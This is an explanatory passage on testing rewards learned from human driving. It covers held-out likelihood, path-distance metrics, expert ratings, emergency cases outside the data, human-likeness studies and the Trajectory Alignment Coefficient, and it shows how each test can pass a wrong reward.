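In the ten-driver highway experiment, the true rewards were unknown, so the researchers couldn't calculate the error in the weights they had recovered. Instead, they compared the drivers' scores on each recovered reward with the score of a policy trained on it. The policy followed simple driving rules with adjustable parameters. If a reward explains a group's driving, the group should score nearly as well as a policy trained to maximise that reward, and better than the other drivers.

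This test can't show whether a reward is right if training fails to find the best policy for it. That must have happened with the clear-road drivers, because the policy trained for them scored below human drivers on its own reward, and the best policy for that reward couldn't.

Drivers who score far below a policy trained on the learned reward may have different aims, or they may have the same aims and less skill. Scores closer to the policy's would also have been ambiguous. If the reward is zero for everything, for example, every driver ties with the policy, and the reward seems to explain their driving perfectly.

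### What a good fit can miss

A more common test is to hold back some recorded drives and calculate how probable they are under the learned reward. This can reveal that a reward fits only its training data, but an incorrect reward can still predict well. For example, the ramp model with an added penalty for creeping predicted single merges perfectly even though it misdescribed every driver.

An average over ordinary driving also gives emergencies almost no weight. To build *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving for rare and difficult situations, and kept about 0.03% of it after human review. Suppose that, compared with reward B, reward A raises the log-probability of the driver's choice by 0.001 in ordinary moments but lowers it by 3 in that 0.03%. Reward A still gets the better average score, even though it makes the driver's choice about 20 times less likely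 in every difficult moment.

Researchers also measure the distance between the endpoints of the predicted path and the human's. Huang, Wu and Lv call their version "human likeness" and count only the closest of the three most probable paths. If a ramp offered only three options, every reward would get a perfect score, including one that ranked the driver's actual choice last. Their real scenes had about 30 candidates, so the problem is much milder, but the measure still can't show whether the human's manoeuvre ranked first or third.

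A path can also be far from the recorded one and just as good. Among 19 systems submitted to *WOD-E2E*, distance from the recorded path and expert ratings agreed only roughly. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but was rated lower than most of the others.

The benchmark's ratings reduce this problem, because a system gets the score of whichever of the three rated paths it matches best. To get that path's full score at normal road speeds, the system must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of the path after three seconds, with wider limits after five. In one scene, the experts rated both staying in lane and changing lanes, and a system that drove between the two got the minimum score of 4.

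Using experts' scores is an improvement on comparing every path with one recorded drive, but the minimum score doesn't show how bad a mistake is. A path that nobody rated gets a 4 whether it is harmless or ends in a crash. The experts' scores also depend on how heavily each fault is weighted. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety problem and 1 for needless braking, and raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

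### An emergency outside the data

Two rewards can fit recorded driving equally well and still give different values in an emergency. Suppose the merge with weights of 3, 1 and −1 has a fourth option that hits the other car but would also earn 14 before any crash penalty. One learned reward subtracts 10 points for the crash and another subtracts 1,000. Under the exponential model, the first implies a crash in about one merge in 30,000, and the second implies practically none. A thousand recorded merges without a crash are 97% as probable under the first reward as under the second, so an analyst can't tell from them which is right.

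Suppose a mattress falls off a truck ahead. The car can brake hard, which carries a 4-point penalty for lost progress and jerk, or swerve into the next lane, which carries a 1-point penalty and a 5% risk of a crash.

| Crash penalty | Brake hard | Swerve | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | −1 − 0.05 × 10 = −1.5 | Swerve |
| 1,000 | −4 | −1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −51 | Brake hard |

The choice changes at a penalty of 60, and nothing in the recorded merges indicates which side of 60 the driver is on.

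A theoretical result explains why matching good driving isn't enough. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gives conditions under which planning with a learned reward loses little true return. The learned reward must be close to the true one for some near-optimal policy and meet a monotonicity condition, which the paper compares to pessimism. Roughly, the learned reward may undervalue things that good drivers never do, but it mustn't overvalue them. If the true penalty for such an action is 1,000, a learned penalty of 10 breaks the monotonicity condition but not the closeness condition.

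### Driving that looks human

If matching recorded driving isn't enough, researchers can ask people whether a car drives like a person. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, Woo and Ahn (2024) showed 92 people 16 simulator videos of one car cutting in front of another and asked whether a human was driving the car that cut in.

| What controlled the car | Share who thought it was human |
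|---|---|
| A human | 69% |
| A model minimising a hand-written cost | 74% |
| A model based on game theory | 63% |
| Fixed rules | 35% |

The differences between the human and the first two models weren't statistically significant. In a smaller test, where people drove the car being cut off, the human scored 75%, both of those models scored 62.5%, and the fixed rules scored 12.5%.

Woo and Ahn used recorded traffic to model how the other driver would respond, but they wrote the cost by hand, with terms for safety, comfort, getting ahead, keeping speed and completing the lane change. Driving that optimizes a reward nobody inferred from a driver can therefore pass as human, so passing is weak evidence that a learned reward matches what drivers want.

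When asked for reasons, people in the smaller test mentioned gradual steering and a sideways speed that rose and then fell. Woo and Ahn then reshaped their cost function to produce these patterns. An engineer could do the same to any reward, making the car look more human without changing when it goes first or yields.

### Simulators and new roads

Using a learned reward to control a simulated car can reveal faults even when the reward fits the human driving data well. For example, Siebinga and colleagues' simulated drivers often crashed or left the road where the human had changed lanes safely. But the results also depend on the simulator and the training method. Muslimani and colleagues warn that designers who judge rewards by the behaviour of trained policies may end up with a reward that suits only one algorithm or environment.

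The metric used to score a simulated drive can also penalize good driving. *DriveCritic* reports that expert human drivers average only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1 on EPDMS, NAVSIM's extended score. They lose points mostly for progress and lane keeping, often because they slowed down or moved over for a good reason. A learned reward that reproduced their driving perfectly would get the same score, so tuning it to score higher would make it less accurate.

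Testing a learned reward on a new road is harder than testing it on the road where the demonstrations were recorded. Jin and colleagues used a grid of red and blue squares in which a square was worth +1 if the three-by-three block centred on it had four blue squares, and −1 if it had five. Two of their methods did well on the grid where they had seen demonstrations, but one did significantly better than the other on a new grid. Testing only on the original grid would have hidden much of this difference.

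On real roads, the best version of this test would change a condition so that the remaining candidate rewards predict different behaviour. Two rewards that agree on a dry ramp may disagree on an icy one, where pushing ahead often fails. However, a bad result could mean that drivers on the new road want something different, and the analyst can still check the predictions only against their behaviour.

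### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025 for comparing a reward function's ranking with a person's is called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). Its formula is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.

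In the paper's example, a reward function gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward function matches the person's preferences on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 corrects the mismatched pair and raises TAC to 1.

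Rescaling the reward doesn't affect the score, and neither does potential shaping if the drives start from the same distribution of states. But the score doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. The reward that would lead a car to accept a 10% risk of crashing scores 0.67. A reward that ranked staying parked above a successful trip, and got everything else right, would get the same score, although a car following it would never start a trip.

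In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 11 practitioners judged reward functions for a simulated creature that had to find food and water on a four-by-four grid and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with TAC, and 95% with both TAC and a chart comparing the rankings. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale when they had TAC.

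The researchers generated the supposed expert ranking from the task's true score, the number of steps without hunger, and used the same score to decide which reward was better. This evidence that TAC helps therefore comes from a problem that had a true reward.

The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), is closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to each clip in a pair, and six also saw TAC. Landers trained on those six people's final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

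Both studies deliberately used varied trajectories, because similar ones can hide a fault in a learned reward. On the grid, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. Far more can go wrong on a road, and the two crash penalties would get the same score if they were tested on 12 ordinary merges.

### When the ranking depends on mood

TAC assumes that a person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person gives both of the opposite rankings of the merge, preferring to go first when hurried and to yield when relaxed. A reward with weights of 3, 1 and −1 scores 1 against the first ranking and −1 against the second. If an analyst pools the two rankings, every pair appears once in each order, so any reward without ties scores 0. The reward that perfectly matches the hurried ranking therefore gets the same score as one that makes the car creep every time.

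The person's mood may also change between questions. While hurried, someone might prefer going first to creeping, and creeping to yielding. After calming down, they might prefer yielding to going first. These preferences form a circle, so a reward can match at most two of the three answers, and the highest possible score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. An analyst who saw only that score might keep adjusting a reward that was already right for one of the moods.

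When the shares are unequal, TAC favors the majority's reward. If 70% of the answers come from hurried trips, the hurried reward scores 0.4 and the relaxed one −0.4. The 2026 paper turns TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC, and proves that in the limit, wrong answers don't change Soft-TAC's best reward as long as they make up fewer than half of the answers for any given pair. This is useful if the minority answers are mistakes, but if they come from relaxed trips, the method discards a real objective as noise. Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling different people's preferences to future work.

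The researchers did learn different styles for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 when they first separated the data, labelling one set of comparisons for aggressive driving and another for timid driving. The aggressive reward had a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, while the timid reward had no weight on overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. Cars trained on the two rewards drove very differently. A single pooled score could not have shown that each reward was right for its purpose.

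*DriveCritic* hints that mood might matter most when two paths differ only in progress. Its annotator, after discarding pairs too ambiguous to judge, preferred the human's path in 91.7% of pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, but in only 60.4% of pairs that differed just in progress. One person's answers can't show whether the choices in the second group depended on mood or on details of the scene, but a hurried judge and a relaxed one would probably disagree more about progress than about moving over for a stopped car.

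### Choosing tests that disagree

Since each test passes some bad rewards, an analyst needs several that fail in different ways.

| Error in the learned reward | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|
| It merges two opposed groups of drivers | Use each driver's first merge to predict the second |
| It ignores the harm of blocking two lanes | Train a car on it in traffic that reacts, and have people judge the result |
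| It fits only the roads in the data | Try it on a ramp with a different length or less grip |
| Its crash penalty is too small | Have people rank staged emergencies, including risky choices |
| It suits only one mood | Collect separate rankings for hurried and relaxed trips |

Staged drives are most useful when the remaining candidate rewards favor different actions. One honest answer about the mattress would distinguish a penalty of 10 from one of 1,000, while ten thousand more ordinary merges would barely help. If a car trained on a reward drives badly, the analyst should also train it with a second algorithm before concluding that the reward is wrong, because the first algorithm may be at fault.

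Even together, these checks would miss a mistake in the scale of a mood's weights, which matters when the car has to average across moods. They would also miss a mood that nobody recorded and a flaw that matters only in an emergency nobody staged.

The hardest error to find is one that drivers and judges share. Suppose people overestimate how likely a collision is when they merge into a short gap. They leave more room on the road, prefer more room in the simulator and give higher rankings to videos that show more room. If the learned reward represented this false belief as a strong dislike of short gaps, it would pass every test in the table. Finding the error would require asking people how likely they think a collision is and comparing their answers with how often such merges end in one.
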